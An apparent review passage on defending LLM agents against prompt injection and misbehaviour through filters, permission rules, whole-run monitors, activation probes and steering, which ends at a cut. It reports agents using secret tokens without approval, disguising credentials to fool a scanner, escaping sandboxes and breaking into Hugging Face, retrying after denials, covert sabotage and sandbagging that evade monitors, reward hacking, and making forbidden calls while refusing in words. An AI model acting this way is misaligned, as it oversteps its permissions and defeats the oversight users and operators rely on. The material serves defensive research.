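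Because the gate is cautious, it missed 23% of harmful prompts on Llama and 19% on Qwen. It also measures whether the model is already inclined to refuse, not whether the request is harmful. Llama's refusal rates therefore stayed the same or fell slightly, for example from 93.5% to 92.3% on one set. ALTSTEER improves refusals the model would have given anyway. If an agent no longer treats a request as something to refuse, the average will probably be below zero and the gate will stay shut.

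## The case for monitoring and filtering: watch the agent and block what it should not do

An agent changes nothing outside the model until its scaffold runs a tool call. If the email assistant writes a command that forwards the invoice to a stranger, a separate check can block the command before the scaffold runs it. The check doesn't depend on whether the command came from a planted instruction, a misread request or overeagerness.

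Many lapses do not resemble the harmful prompts that engineers use to build refusal vectors. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for its flagship model, describes one from a simulation of coding work inside the company. A user asked the agent to investigate duplicate notifications. The agent found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. The request was harmless and no attacker was involved, so a refusal vector would have had little to act on. A monitor that receives both the request and the agent's commands can flag that the user never approved using the token.

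A separate monitor is also easier to maintain. The operator can run a new version over last month's sessions, count what it catches and misses, and swap it in without changing the agent. A new steering vector changes how the agent behaves, so the operator also has to retest the agent's ordinary work. A monitor that works from text can be used with closed models too.

### Output filters and permission rules

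Suppose the assistant has read the supplier's email and written a tool call that contains a recipient, a covering note and the invoice. An output filter scores that text and blocks the call if the score is too high. This works well when the text itself is harmful, as in a message that impersonates the company's bank. But an invoice with a polite note looks like ordinary business. The problem is that the user never asked anyone to send it, which a classifier that reads only the outgoing message cannot detect.

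*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong et al., 2026) tested a keyword filter, a second model acting as judge, and four defences that reword or mark the text an agent reads. The tests covered nine open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters in 576 banking scenarios with planted instructions. Without a defence, attackers hijacked between 82% and 100% of the runs, depending on the model. Nearly all the defences failed, and one of the rewording methods raised the hijack rate of the most resistant model by about one percentage point.

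Those models are far weaker than the best current agents. In OpenAI's own automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections. In a harder test by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, even with Astra's safeguards on. So an attacker who can send many emails still has a reasonable chance of success, and something outside the model has to deal with the attempts that get through.

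A permission rule can do this without judging any text. The scaffold lets the assistant read the inbox and write drafts freely, but requires the user's approval before the assistant sends anything outside the company, empties a folder or opens another mailbox. When the model writes the forwarding call, the scaffold checks the recipient, finds an outside address and holds the call until the user approves it. The supplier's wording makes no difference because the rule doesn't depend on the email's text. However, the rule also interrupts the user for every legitimate message to a customer, and it doesn't protect against a harmful action that its author forgot to list.

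OpenAI tries to reduce the interruptions with "auto-review" in Codex, its coding agent. Ordinary commands run inside a sandbox, a closed-off working area. When a command needs wider permissions, a second model reviews it, then blocks it or asks the user. A block helps only if the agent accepts it, so OpenAI tested what agents do right after a denial. Astra never tried to get around the denial. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying a similar command.

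Astra also comes with a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions on when to stop and ask. OpenAI tested it in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions. For Sol, the policy lowered the rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For Astra, the overall rate went from 3.4% to 3.0%. The rate of data leaks didn't improve, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The policy works only if the model follows it, so an operator who needs a guarantee still has to make the scaffold hold the tool call for confirmation.

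### Monitors that read the whole run

Checks on single calls miss harm that builds up over several steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two runs of an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one, a scanner blocked a command because it contained a login credential. The model disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it, and wrote in its reasoning that this was the purpose. In the other, the user had told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results on a public website.

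OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. In the email case, such a monitor would be a second model that receives the user's request, the six emails, the assistant's reasoning and every call so far. Fetching the mail fits the request. When the assistant writes the forwarding call, the monitor would find a step the user never asked for, and perhaps reasoning that cites the supplier's email as the source of the instruction. The monitor would then pause the session and alert the user, who could let the assistant continue if the alarm was false.

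To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, which some companies would rate as more serious, the model had connected to other machines in its owner's area and tried and failed to reach machines that belonged to other employees.

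OpenAI restored limited access and observed no serious circumvention over the following weeks. It had also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, so this result can't be attributed to the monitor alone. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since been tuning the system to interrupt people less often.

### Alarms and responses in the Hugging Face incident

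The best-known agent failure of 2026 happened in a test that ran without most of these defences. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran the agents without the safety classifiers, system prompts and auto-review that it uses in its products. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the agents escaped their sandbox through a server that supplied software packages, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them solve the test. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July.

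However, OpenAI's monitoring tools had raised alarms well before the break-in. On 27 June, a security tool reported unusual network scanning. Responders traced it to the test and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised against stopping the run. The server failed on 4 July, and after a second alert the next day, OpenAI took it offline and blocked the known weaknesses. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet by another route the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

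OpenAI now plans to monitor the reasoning and actions of every model that has tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If the people on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

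In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters doubts that monitoring an agent's reasoning offers much practical protection. He argues that detecting a problem in one run is different from producing a useful alert across millions of runs. The June alert supports his view, because staff had correctly identified the activity and still let the run continue. OpenAI's claim about its current monitor also concerns an incident whose signs the company already knew.

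A limit of 30 minutes may be short enough for an intrusion that takes days, but an agent can forward an invoice in a second. Zhu and colleagues found that when an attack succeeded, the agents acted on the planted instruction immediately in 89% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A monitor for an email assistant therefore has to finish before the scaffold runs the call, so the user waits at every checked step.

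Since September, OpenAI has monitored all external use of Astra that involves tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this monitoring has a "significant compute cost". The company still regards the model's own training as the main protection and monitoring as an added layer.

### Falling chain-of-thought monitorability

Much of this monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI compared monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. Those that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that read only the actions. But the reasoning revealed less about Astra's behaviour than about Sol's, mainly because Astra writes less of it and sometimes almost none. Monitors that read everything also did worse on Astra than on Sol. Monitors that read only the actions did better on Astra, partly because in one test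 both models smuggled out confidential figures and Astra hid them less skilfully.

OpenAI also measured how well models can control their own reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. A model that can control its reasoning on request won't necessarily do so to deceive a monitor. But this ability makes a clean reasoning record weaker evidence, because the model could have left something out.

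When OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly sabotage a coding project, monitors that read only its reasoning missed much more than they had with Sol. A monitor OpenAI designed for the test, which also read Astra's actions, missed almost nothing. The production system did worse, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that summons the security team. As the news site Transformer pointed out, OpenAI admitted in the same system card that it would probably not catch Astra covertly underperforming on purpose.

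This loss matters less if the email assistant forwards the invoice, because the call is visible whatever the reasoning contains. OpenAI found that many highly destructive actions were incriminating enough by themselves. But if the assistant leaves a fraud warning out of the summary, only the reasoning might show whether the omission was deliberate. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that takes little thought. However, Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning.

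### Probes that read activations and leave them alone

OpenAI is now investigating activation monitoring as an alternative that would not depend on what the model writes. In the email case, a probe would score the activation just before the assistant responds to the supplier's message, and a high score would alert the scaffold. Because the probe does not change the activations, a bad probe can't make the model's answers worse.

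A probe can also use a direction that predicts the problem without controlling it. The two directions that were useless for steering in *CounterSteer* could therefore still have worked for detection.

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite classifiers from OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that activations can reveal requests about harmful topics. They tested whether activations also reveal that an agent has just read a planted instruction. They recorded activations from eight open models, with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, during simulated tasks such as office work and messaging. They then trained a probe to classify each of the agent's turns by whether the latest tool result contained an attack. The training data covered eight combinations of task type, attack and agent instructions, and the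 test data covered 16 combinations in which all three were new.

The probes reached an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen turn with an attack scores higher than a randomly chosen turn without one, so guessing gives 0.5. For one 8-billion-parameter model, 256 training examples were enough to reach 0.909. The probes also scored 0.999 and 0.992 on the two models tested against an attack in which another model kept rewriting an injection until the agent obeyed it. That attack was aimed only at the agent, though, and an attacker who also knew about the probe could look for wording that the agent obeys and the probe fails to detect.

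Many agents obeyed injected instructions even when the injection could be detected from their activations. Dong and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action. An outside system can read the activations and intervene. When the probe flagged an injection, their software started the model's reasoning with a short warning about injected instructions. On difficult tasks, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 34.6% to 0% for a 27-billion-parameter one.

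The alarm alone would be a poor reason to stop the assistant, because it fires whenever an email contains an attack, even one the assistant was going to ignore. Zhu and colleagues tried to detect the hijacking itself. They read the activations as the agent filled in a tool call and blocked unauthorised calls before the agent committed to them, and they report high accuracy on several models. Reading activations this late may work less well on new attacks, at least for a probe that detects exposure to an attack. Dong and colleagues found that their signal was strongest near the start of the agent's turn and transferred less well once the agent had written the call.

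Probes may be useful for closed models too. Dong and colleagues fed transcripts from other agents into the 8-billion-parameter model and applied its probe, which did about as well as each agent's own probe. A company could run a small open model beside a closed agent and read the small model's activations. This would only detect what the transcript shows, so it couldn't replace access to the agent's own activations for detecting something the agent hasn't written down.

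Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining models' internals, has applied probes to a different lapse, in which agents satisfy a test's scoring without doing the task, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to do. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) found this behaviour in 50% to 96% of runs across three of the most capable open models and three common agent benchmarks. Its definition is broad enough to include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that nearly every run involved something dangerous.

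Goodfire found its direction by difference in means, using simple made-up coding examples. To check what the direction represents, the team looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. They found a passage about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests and another about a program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. This suggests that the direction represents gaming a measure in general rather than a quirk of the coding examples. Goodfire says that its probes catch cases that reasoning monitors miss, and that having a second model read every transcript would be too slow and expensive. An operator could use the alarms to pause a run or to find tests that are impossible to pass honestly.

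### Adding up small changes across turns

A probe that scores one turn at a time has the same weakness as a filter that checks one call at a time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, therefore measure how the activation changes over the whole session. Their system, DART, records the activation h₀ after the system prompt and another after each new piece of text, such as a user message or tool result. It scores each change along a direction u that separates harmful steps from harmless ones, and adds up the scores:

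A = (h₁ − h₀)·u + (h₂ − h₁)·u + … + (hₙ − hₙ₋₁)·u = (hₙ − h₀)·u

The middle terms cancel, so the total depends only on how far the session has moved since it began. The separate scores are still useful, because the text with the largest score is the text that moved the session most.

Ordinary steps also move the activation, which can cause false alarms in long sessions. Suppose the average harmful step is (0.8, 0.5) and the average harmless one is (0, 0.1). The difference in means is w = (0.8, 0.4), so a harmful step scores 0.84 and a harmless one scores 0.04. With a threshold of 1.5 on the total score, two harmful steps set off the alarm, but so do 40 harmless ones, which add up to 1.6. Raising the threshold to allow for long sessions would let short attacks through.

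Wang and colleagues instead remove the part of w that lies along the average harmless step. In the example, this leaves u = (0.8, 0). A harmful step then scores 0.64 and a harmless one scores 0, so three harmful steps total 1.92, while the harmless session stays at zero however long it runs. DART also removes the main directions in which real harmless steps vary around their average.

Tests of DART covered six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. In one benchmark, only about a quarter of the steps showed signs of the attack. The plain direction caught 7% to 40% of these attacks, depending on the model, and the corrected one caught 60% to 85% with no false alarms. In the other benchmark, every step contributed to the harm. DART caught every attack but also flagged 12% of the harmless sessions on average. Each check took 0.14 to 0.56 seconds.

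When DART detects a suspicious step, it adds a reminder to the agent's input identifying the step, with an instruction not to carry it out. On the second benchmark, DART detected every attack, but 25% still succeeded, down from 84%. Wang and colleagues chose reminders because halting the agent would also prevent it from finishing legitimate work. For an irreversible step, such as sending the invoice, an operator could use the same alarm to hold the call.

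### GAVEL's rules over activations

An operator can't tell from a single score what set off the alarm. A project called GAVEL is meant to make alarms easier to understand and adjust. According to SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026), GAVEL looks for activation patterns that correspond to small "cognitive elements", such as creating content or handling personal information. Operators combine these elements into logical rules that describe a threat such as phishing. A rule for the email assistant might raise an alarm when the activations show signs of both following an instruction in retrieved text and sending a company document.

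GAVEL proposes that people share the elements and rules openly, as security teams already do with rules for Snort, which looks for known attack patterns in network traffic, and YARA, which does the same for malicious files. An operator could then change a rule without training a new probe. Because the rules work on activations and not on particular words, translating or rewording an attack should help the attacker less. However, a rule depends on reliable detection of its elements, and one that needs two elements together fails if either is missed. According to SC Media, GAVEL is still a research project.

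### False alarms when misbehaviour is rare

Serious misbehaviour by good agents is now rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra, and its monitor flagged 34 for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. If all 34 were genuine, a monitor that caught them but also wrongly flagged 1% of the other tasks would raise about 540 false alarms, or about 16 for every real one. People may start to dismiss alarms when so few are real.

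Test results can understate the proportion of alarms that would be false in real use. In the strictest test by Dong and colleagues, about a quarter of one model's turns contained an attack, and the share in a real inbox would be far lower. As attacks become rarer, a larger proportion of alarms are false, but AUROC stays the same.

An operator can reduce the work of monitoring by checking in stages. A probe scans every step, a slower monitor examines the steps the probe flags, and a person reviews only those that still look suspicious. Most of the assistant's work skips the slow checks, so the user rarely has to wait. But an attack the probe misses never reaches the monitor unless a permission rule also sends every outside email there.

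## Do safety components fall silent in agents, or stay active without controlling the action?

The agents that Dong and colleagues tested often obeyed planted instructions that a probe could detect. Detecting the instructions is enough to raise an alarm, but steering has to change what the agent does. Whether steering can do that depends on why the agent obeyed the instructions.

One explanation is that the safety signal has faded. After reading six emails, calling three tools and writing some reasoning, an agent may retain only a weak trace of whatever would have made it refuse the same request in chat. Strengthening that trace should then restore the safe behaviour, as supporters of steering hope. Another explanation is that the signal is still present but has little influence on which tool call the model writes. Strengthening it might then make the email assistant say that it shouldn't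 forward the invoice, without stopping it from doing so.

An agent's behaviour alone can't show whether its safety signal has faded or is still present without controlling the action, but probes and steering vectors can help. If the signal has faded, a probe should detect it poorly when the agent chooses its action. If the signal is present but doesn't control the choice, the probe should detect it well, and steering the activations along a direction that controls the safety judgment should barely change the action.

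### The same request with and without tools

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two open models the same banking requests with and without a tool that could transfer money. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment to get under it. Some requests were plain, and others described the transfer as an internal adjustment, required arithmetic, cited an administrator's authority or claimed an emergency, but none was an attack.

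Without the tool, Llama 3.1 70B never advised breaking the rules. With it, the model broke or tried to break them in 63% of the plain requests, 85% of the internal adjustments and 12% of the emergencies. Mistral 7B followed the rules on plain requests but not in 76% of the internal adjustments. (The paper's abstract credits both models with perfect compliance in chat, but its results show Mistral giving rule-breaking advice in 2% to 18% of cases in three categories.)

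In one example, a user asked to transfer $2,000. The chatbot cited the limit and declined. The agent said it would make two transfers and then made them. Its words and actions agreed, so having the tool seems to have changed the decision itself. Refusing is also easier for a chatbot, which couldn't have moved the money anyway. The experiment covers only one task and two models that are now old.

Yu and colleagues also compared an environment that blocked forbidden transfers with one that allowed them. On arithmetic requests, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases in the first environment and completed one in 41% of cases in the second. Yu and colleagues conclude that guardrails can hide a model's unsafe attempts. This is true of any working guardrail, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two rates, because the second environment had no guardrail.

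Much stronger models show a smaller effect. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that handle both images and text, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The harmful requests paired a picture with a question, such as a photo of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same. Each model answered once directly and once with tools for zooming in, labelling objects, reading text in the image and running code.

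With tools, the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points on average. It rose for every model, for example from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4. The tools only examined the picture, so the harm was in the written answer. Using tools therefore made the models less reliable at refusing, even when no tool call was dangerous.

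Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for cases where a model's words and actions contradict each other. They gave six models tools that could reach confidential records and asked for data the models should not access, mostly using jailbreaks. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, the model both made a forbidden call and refused in its final reply in 219 runs, about 5% of the runs with that prompt. GPT-5.2 did this most often. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of its 266 refusals came with a forbidden call.

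Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text that came after the last tool call. A model could therefore have fetched the records, seen that they were confidential and only then declined to pass them on. In such a run, the safety judgment came after the call, so the run doesn't show that the model ignored a judgment it had already made.

Some of the reasoning is harder to explain as a faded safety signal. An automated keyword search classified 222 of 254 unsafe runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as cases in which the model recognised a risk and went ahead. The same pattern appears in a separate run, where the model identified a jailbreak and resolved not to help anyone bypass security. It then tried to read four production credentials, reasoning that the system's access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The controls blocked the attempt, but the model had written out its safety judgment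 in full before making the call. The keyword search is rough, and newer models may behave better, but the safety signal doesn't seem to have faded in this example.

### Evidence that the signal fades

Takehi and colleagues suspect that tool output obscures the harmful request. To check, they took requests that a model had refused without tools and counted how often it failed to refuse them with tools. Failures were close to zero when the model called no tool and rose as it made one, two, and three or more calls. This is consistent with the safety signal fading as tool output accumulates, but the extra calls may instead result from compliance, since a model that makes three calls may already have been complying before it made them.

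Their next test avoids this problem because it changes the input directly. They repeated the original request and image just before the final answer, and the rate of failed refusals fell by 7.6% on average. The tools' output seemed to matter little. When they replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the whole image unchanged, the failure rate stayed at about 34%.

Tools also changed how the models refused. Among requests that models refused both with and without tools, 52.3% of the refusals with tools opened by describing the image, compared with under a fifth of those without. Takehi and colleagues take this as a sign that describing what the tools found displaces attention to safety. All of this evidence comes from written replies, so it doesn't show what happened to any safety signal inside the models.

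Longer sessions can also make agents safer. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven open models between 0 and 20 ordinary tasks before a harmful request. Llama-3.1-8B avoided the harmful action in 5.7% of cases when the request came first and in 57.8% after 20 tasks. The safest model, a 26-billion-parameter Gemma, improved from 82.9% to 91.8%, and the other five also improved.

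These results can both be true because the extra text sits in different places. In the image tests, tool calls come between the harmful request and the answer. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the ordinary tasks come first, and the harmful request is the newest instruction when the model responds. If distance from the relevant text explains the difference, the email assistant will have more trouble following limits the user set at the start of a long session than refusing a harmful request that has just arrived.

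The users' ordinary requests seem to account for most of the improvement in safety. Safety still improved when Sun and colleagues kept those requests but replaced the agent's responses with random text, stock agreement or nothing. They suggest that a series of ordinary tasks puts the model more firmly in the role of an agent, and that it is more cautious in that role.

They also recorded activations as each model began its response to the harmful request. A straight boundary separated the runs that ended safely from the others with more than 90% accuracy, and activations moved towards the safe side as the number of earlier tasks grew. However, the team used the outcomes to draw the boundary, and runs with more earlier tasks ended safely more often, so some movement towards the safe side was bound to appear. The results show a correlation between activations and behaviour, but not whether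 pushing an activation across the boundary would make an agent safer.

### Correct judgments that do not govern the action

*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the two explanations more directly by reading and editing activations in Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Each scenario contains a task, some facts, a policy and a choice of tools. The policies cover, for example, who may receive data and whether someone has approved a change.

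The model gets the same scenario as a judgment prompt, where it labels a proposed action ALLOW or BLOCK, and as an action prompt, where it produces the next tool call. In the main tests, the proposed action would work but the policy forbids it, so the model can't reject it merely because it would fail.

Qwen judged correctly but still preferred the forbidden action in 16 of 60 test scenarios, Mistral in 35 and Gemma in all 60.

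To check whether the safety information was still present when the model acted, Chen and colleagues trained a probe on activations from the judgment prompts and applied it unchanged to activations from the action prompts. They removed giveaway words such as ALLOW and BLOCK, and tested the probe on kinds of policy it had not seen in training. It reached an AUROC of 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral (guessing would give 0.5). These are the best results over all layers, so they somewhat overstate the probe's performance, but the information was clearly still present.

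The probe's threshold transferred less well than its ranking. In a separate, easier test on Gemma, the probe ranked the action prompts perfectly, but with its old threshold it classified them no better than chance. A new threshold raised its accuracy to 100%. An operator who trains a probe on judgments and uses it to monitor actions should therefore recalibrate the threshold on actions.

The team then asked whether the variables behind the judgment also control the action. They measured the model's preference for the forbidden call with a margin:

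margin = score(forbidden call) − log(sum of exp(score) over the alternatives)

A call's score is the average log probability of its tokens. Suppose forwarding the invoice scores −0.4, archiving the email −1.2 and drafting a summary −1.6. The two alternatives to forwarding combine to about −0.69, so the margin in favour of forwarding is about 0.29, and steering works if it lowers that margin.

Next, they made two vectors for each model. The judgment vector is the direction in which a small change to the activation pushes the verdict most strongly towards BLOCK, averaged over many training scenarios. The action vector is the direction that lowers the action margin fastest, averaged in the same way. They scaled both to the same length and added each to only the last token before the model's choice. In the table, positive effects are safer.

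| | Qwen3-32B | Gemma3-27B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment vector's effect on the judgment | 0.88 | 42.66 | 6.52 |
| Judgment vector's effect on the action | 0.0020 | −0.0017 | 0.0007 |
| Action vector's effect on the action | 0.0951 | 0.0457 | 0.0641 |
| Judgment vector's action effect as a share of the action vector's | 2.1% | 3.6% | 1.0% |

The judgment vector reliably moved the verdict towards BLOCK but had only 1.0% to 3.6% of the action vector's effect on the action. In Gemma, this small effect was in the wrong direction. At the other strengths tested, the judgment vector's effect on the action stayed below 11% of the action vector's. An engineer who checked only the verdict would have thought the judgment vector worked very well.

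The action vector had some built-in advantage, because the team fitted it to the score they then measured. The notable result is that the judgment vector had almost no effect. The action vector's effect was also modest. In the invoice example, a push of 0.095 lowers the margin from about 0.29 to 0.19, and the assistant still prefers to forward the invoice. In Mistral, at the layer shown in the table, the action vector was also weaker where it was most needed. It moved the margin by 0.024 in the 35 scenarios where the model had judged correctly but preferred the forbidden call, and by 0.118 in the other 25. Four layers earlier, the two groups responded about equally.

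A single vector might miss the part of the judgment that matters for actions, so Chen and colleagues also compared the 16 main directions that control judgment with the 16 that control action. On a scale from 0% for unrelated sets to 100% for identical ones, the two sets overlapped by between 0.9% and 3.3% at each model's main layer, compared with about 0.3% for random directions. Noise can't explain such low figures, because judgment directions from two halves of the data overlapped by about 50%, and so did action directions. In Mistral, the action vector worked just as well after the team removed everything it shared with the judgment directions and restored its length.

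### A written verdict changes the action

An agent often makes its safety judgment and takes its action in the same run, so testing them in separate prompts might understate how much one affects the other. Chen and colleagues therefore put both in a single text: the scenario, then a line giving the safety judgment as BLOCK, then a request for the final action. They added the judgment vector just before the word BLOCK and kept that word fixed, so the edit could affect the action only through the model's internal state, not by changing the written verdict.

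The edit strongly increased the model's preference for BLOCK at that point, by 4.2 in Qwen, 18.7 in Gemma and 6.0 in Mistral. But its effect on the later action was no more than about 0.001 in any model, and the team couldn't distinguish it from the effect of a random vector of the same length. An action vector shifted the margin by 0.044, 0.212 and 0.094, but it had the advantage of being added at the later point, where the model chose its action. The comparison with a random vector doesn't have this imbalance, so it is better evidence that the judgment state had little control over the action.

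Fitted vectors may also push a model into states it would never reach on its own. To rule this out, the team swapped activations at the judgment point between paired scenarios that differed only in whether the policy allowed the action. With the word BLOCK held fixed, the swaps had almost no effect on the action in any model. When the verdict could change, 10 of the 120 swaps in Mistral flipped it, and those moved the action margin by 0.135. Swaps that didn't change the verdict still had almost no effect on the action.

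So most of the effect seems to come from the written verdict. When the researchers put the verdict into the action prompt themselves, writing BLOCK instead of ALLOW shifted the margin towards safety by 0.132 in Qwen, 0.099 in Gemma and 0.152 in Mistral. These shifts were larger than those the action vectors produced in the main test.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treats the written verdict as new input. The word passes through every layer, and later tokens can attend to it as they can to any instruction in the prompt. The edited activation also changes the cache, but that change seems to have little effect on which action the model selects.

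This would also explain why written warnings worked so well for Dong and colleagues, but it makes the image results harder to interpret. Repeating the user's request helped those models refuse, but new text can change a decision even when the older signal is still readable, so the improvement doesn't prove that the signal had faded.

*Says Block, Still Acts* has limits as evidence about agents. The team scored a fixed set of candidate actions and did not let the models carry out tasks. They edited one token, whereas most practical methods edit many. They also steered the verdict on a written policy rather than the refusal direction that most steering methods use. A refusal vector might therefore affect actions more than the judgment vector did, but its effect on words is not enough to show this.

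### Acting or asking in a 35-billion-parameter agent

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, ran Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B as an agent on 50 short scenarios, with tools for searching the web, running code, handling files and asking the user a question. Each run lasted up to five turns and used prepared tool results. There were 1,800 runs in all, across one unsteered condition and 35 steered ones.

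The vectors targeted five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, deference and risk calibration, which here meant readiness to try new approaches, widen the task and tolerate uncertainty. For each trait, Yap wrote pairs of prompts that should bring it out or suppress it, then broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and trained a probe on those features. Each feature has its own direction in the residual stream, so the probe's weights translate into a steering vector:

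v = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

where w₁ is the probe's weight on the first feature and d₁ is that feature's direction.

The autonomy vector worked best. Without steering, the agent asked the user roughly one question per scenario and made 0.3 other tool calls. At a dose of 2, it asked 0.12 questions, made 2.1 other calls, and ran code for the first time. At a dose of 5, it made no tool calls.

At a dose of 2, all five vectors made the agent less likely to consult the user, even though their directions in the residual stream were almost unrelated. Yap concludes that they mainly move the model along one axis, from asking to acting. One of the five was the deference vector, which came from prompts that encourage a model to follow instructions literally and avoid challenging the user. An engineer who chose it by name to keep an agent in check would have made the agent consult the user less.

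The scoring exaggerates the pattern somewhat. A run counted as autonomous if the agent never asked the user anything, so an agent that stopped using tools also counted. The persistence and risk vectors, which had the largest effects on this measure, mostly suppressed tool calls. The experiment also used only positive doses, so it shows that steering can make this agent ask less, but not that subtracting the autonomy vector would make it ask more, which is what a safety team would usually want.

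The risk vector predicts a trait without giving useful control over it. Its probe explained 79.5% of the variation in the labels, and the tool-eagerness probe, which read the same layer, explained 79.2%. At a dose of 3, the tool-eagerness vector raised tool calls other than questions from 0.3 to 4 per scenario, mostly web searches. The risk vector only made the agent do less, leaving 70% of scenarios with no tool call, compared with 38% without steering.

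Yap describes the risk direction as causally inert, which is slightly overstated because it did suppress behaviour. But the study didn't test random vectors for comparison, and any large change to the activations might have had the same effect. Nothing in the results suggests that an operator could use this direction to make an agent more or less cautious.

The autonomy vector's effect also depended on when it was applied. When Yap applied it only during decode, as the model wrote its output, it had no detectable effect at a dose of 1 or 2. At a dose of 2, applying it only during prefill, as the model read its input, raised the number of other tool calls from 0.3 to 1.16, and applying it throughout raised the number to 2.1. Yap infers that prefill determines whether the model acts or asks. But applying the vector during decode did seem to increase the effect when it was also applied during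 prefill, which complicates that inference.

Three-quarters of this model's layers are recurrent, so they carry forward a running summary instead of looking back at every earlier token. This may make the model more dependent on prefill than an ordinary transformer. Alagharu and colleagues changed a standard Llama model's refusals by steering the tokens it generated. Still, a vector that works only on generated tokens would be risky for an agent that reads far more than it writes, and an engineer should compare both phases before relying on either.

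### Steering the choice to use a tool

Steering can still control tool calls, as Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* with five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to start each step with a heading for the type of step, such as reasoning, running code, searching or asking the user. The researchers recorded activations at the mark that opens each heading, and subtracted the average for a tool heading from the average for reasoning headings.

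Adding this vector at the same mark made the models use tools less. On maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B went from 1.93 code calls per problem to 0.35, and its accuracy fell from 51.0% to 48.3%. Projecting the vector out raised the number of calls to 2.25. These opposite effects are good evidence that the vector captures something the model uses to choose its next step.

However, asking more often did not improve the questions. On vague requests that required clarification, projecting out the corresponding vector made Llama-3.1-8B ask more often, with tool calls rising from 3.77 to 4.20 per request, but its score for summarising what the user wanted fell from 70.2 to 59.3. Steering an agent towards asking for confirmation could similarly produce frequent interruptions that don't address the risky step.

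In Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, the direction that best distinguished code steps from reasoning steps gave much weaker control than a simple difference in means. A probe separated the two kinds of heading perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but the model still made 1.235 calls per maths problem when the team steered along the probe's direction. It made 0.235 when they used the difference in means. Russinovich's two directions that detected attacks without changing behaviour fit the same pattern.

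The headings probably made control easier because they reduce the choice of the next step to a single token. Chen, Siu and colleagues tested how much the vector depended on the headings by applying a vector fitted to them to Llama-3.1-8B when the model wrote its actions in another format. It still removed 63.9% of the code calls. A vector fitted to the other format removed only 15.5% of the calls when the model used the headings. The study also examined unnecessary tool use, where a model can often solve the problem another way, rather than harmful actions. Refusal directions still affect whether agents refuse.

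### Directions fitted to actions

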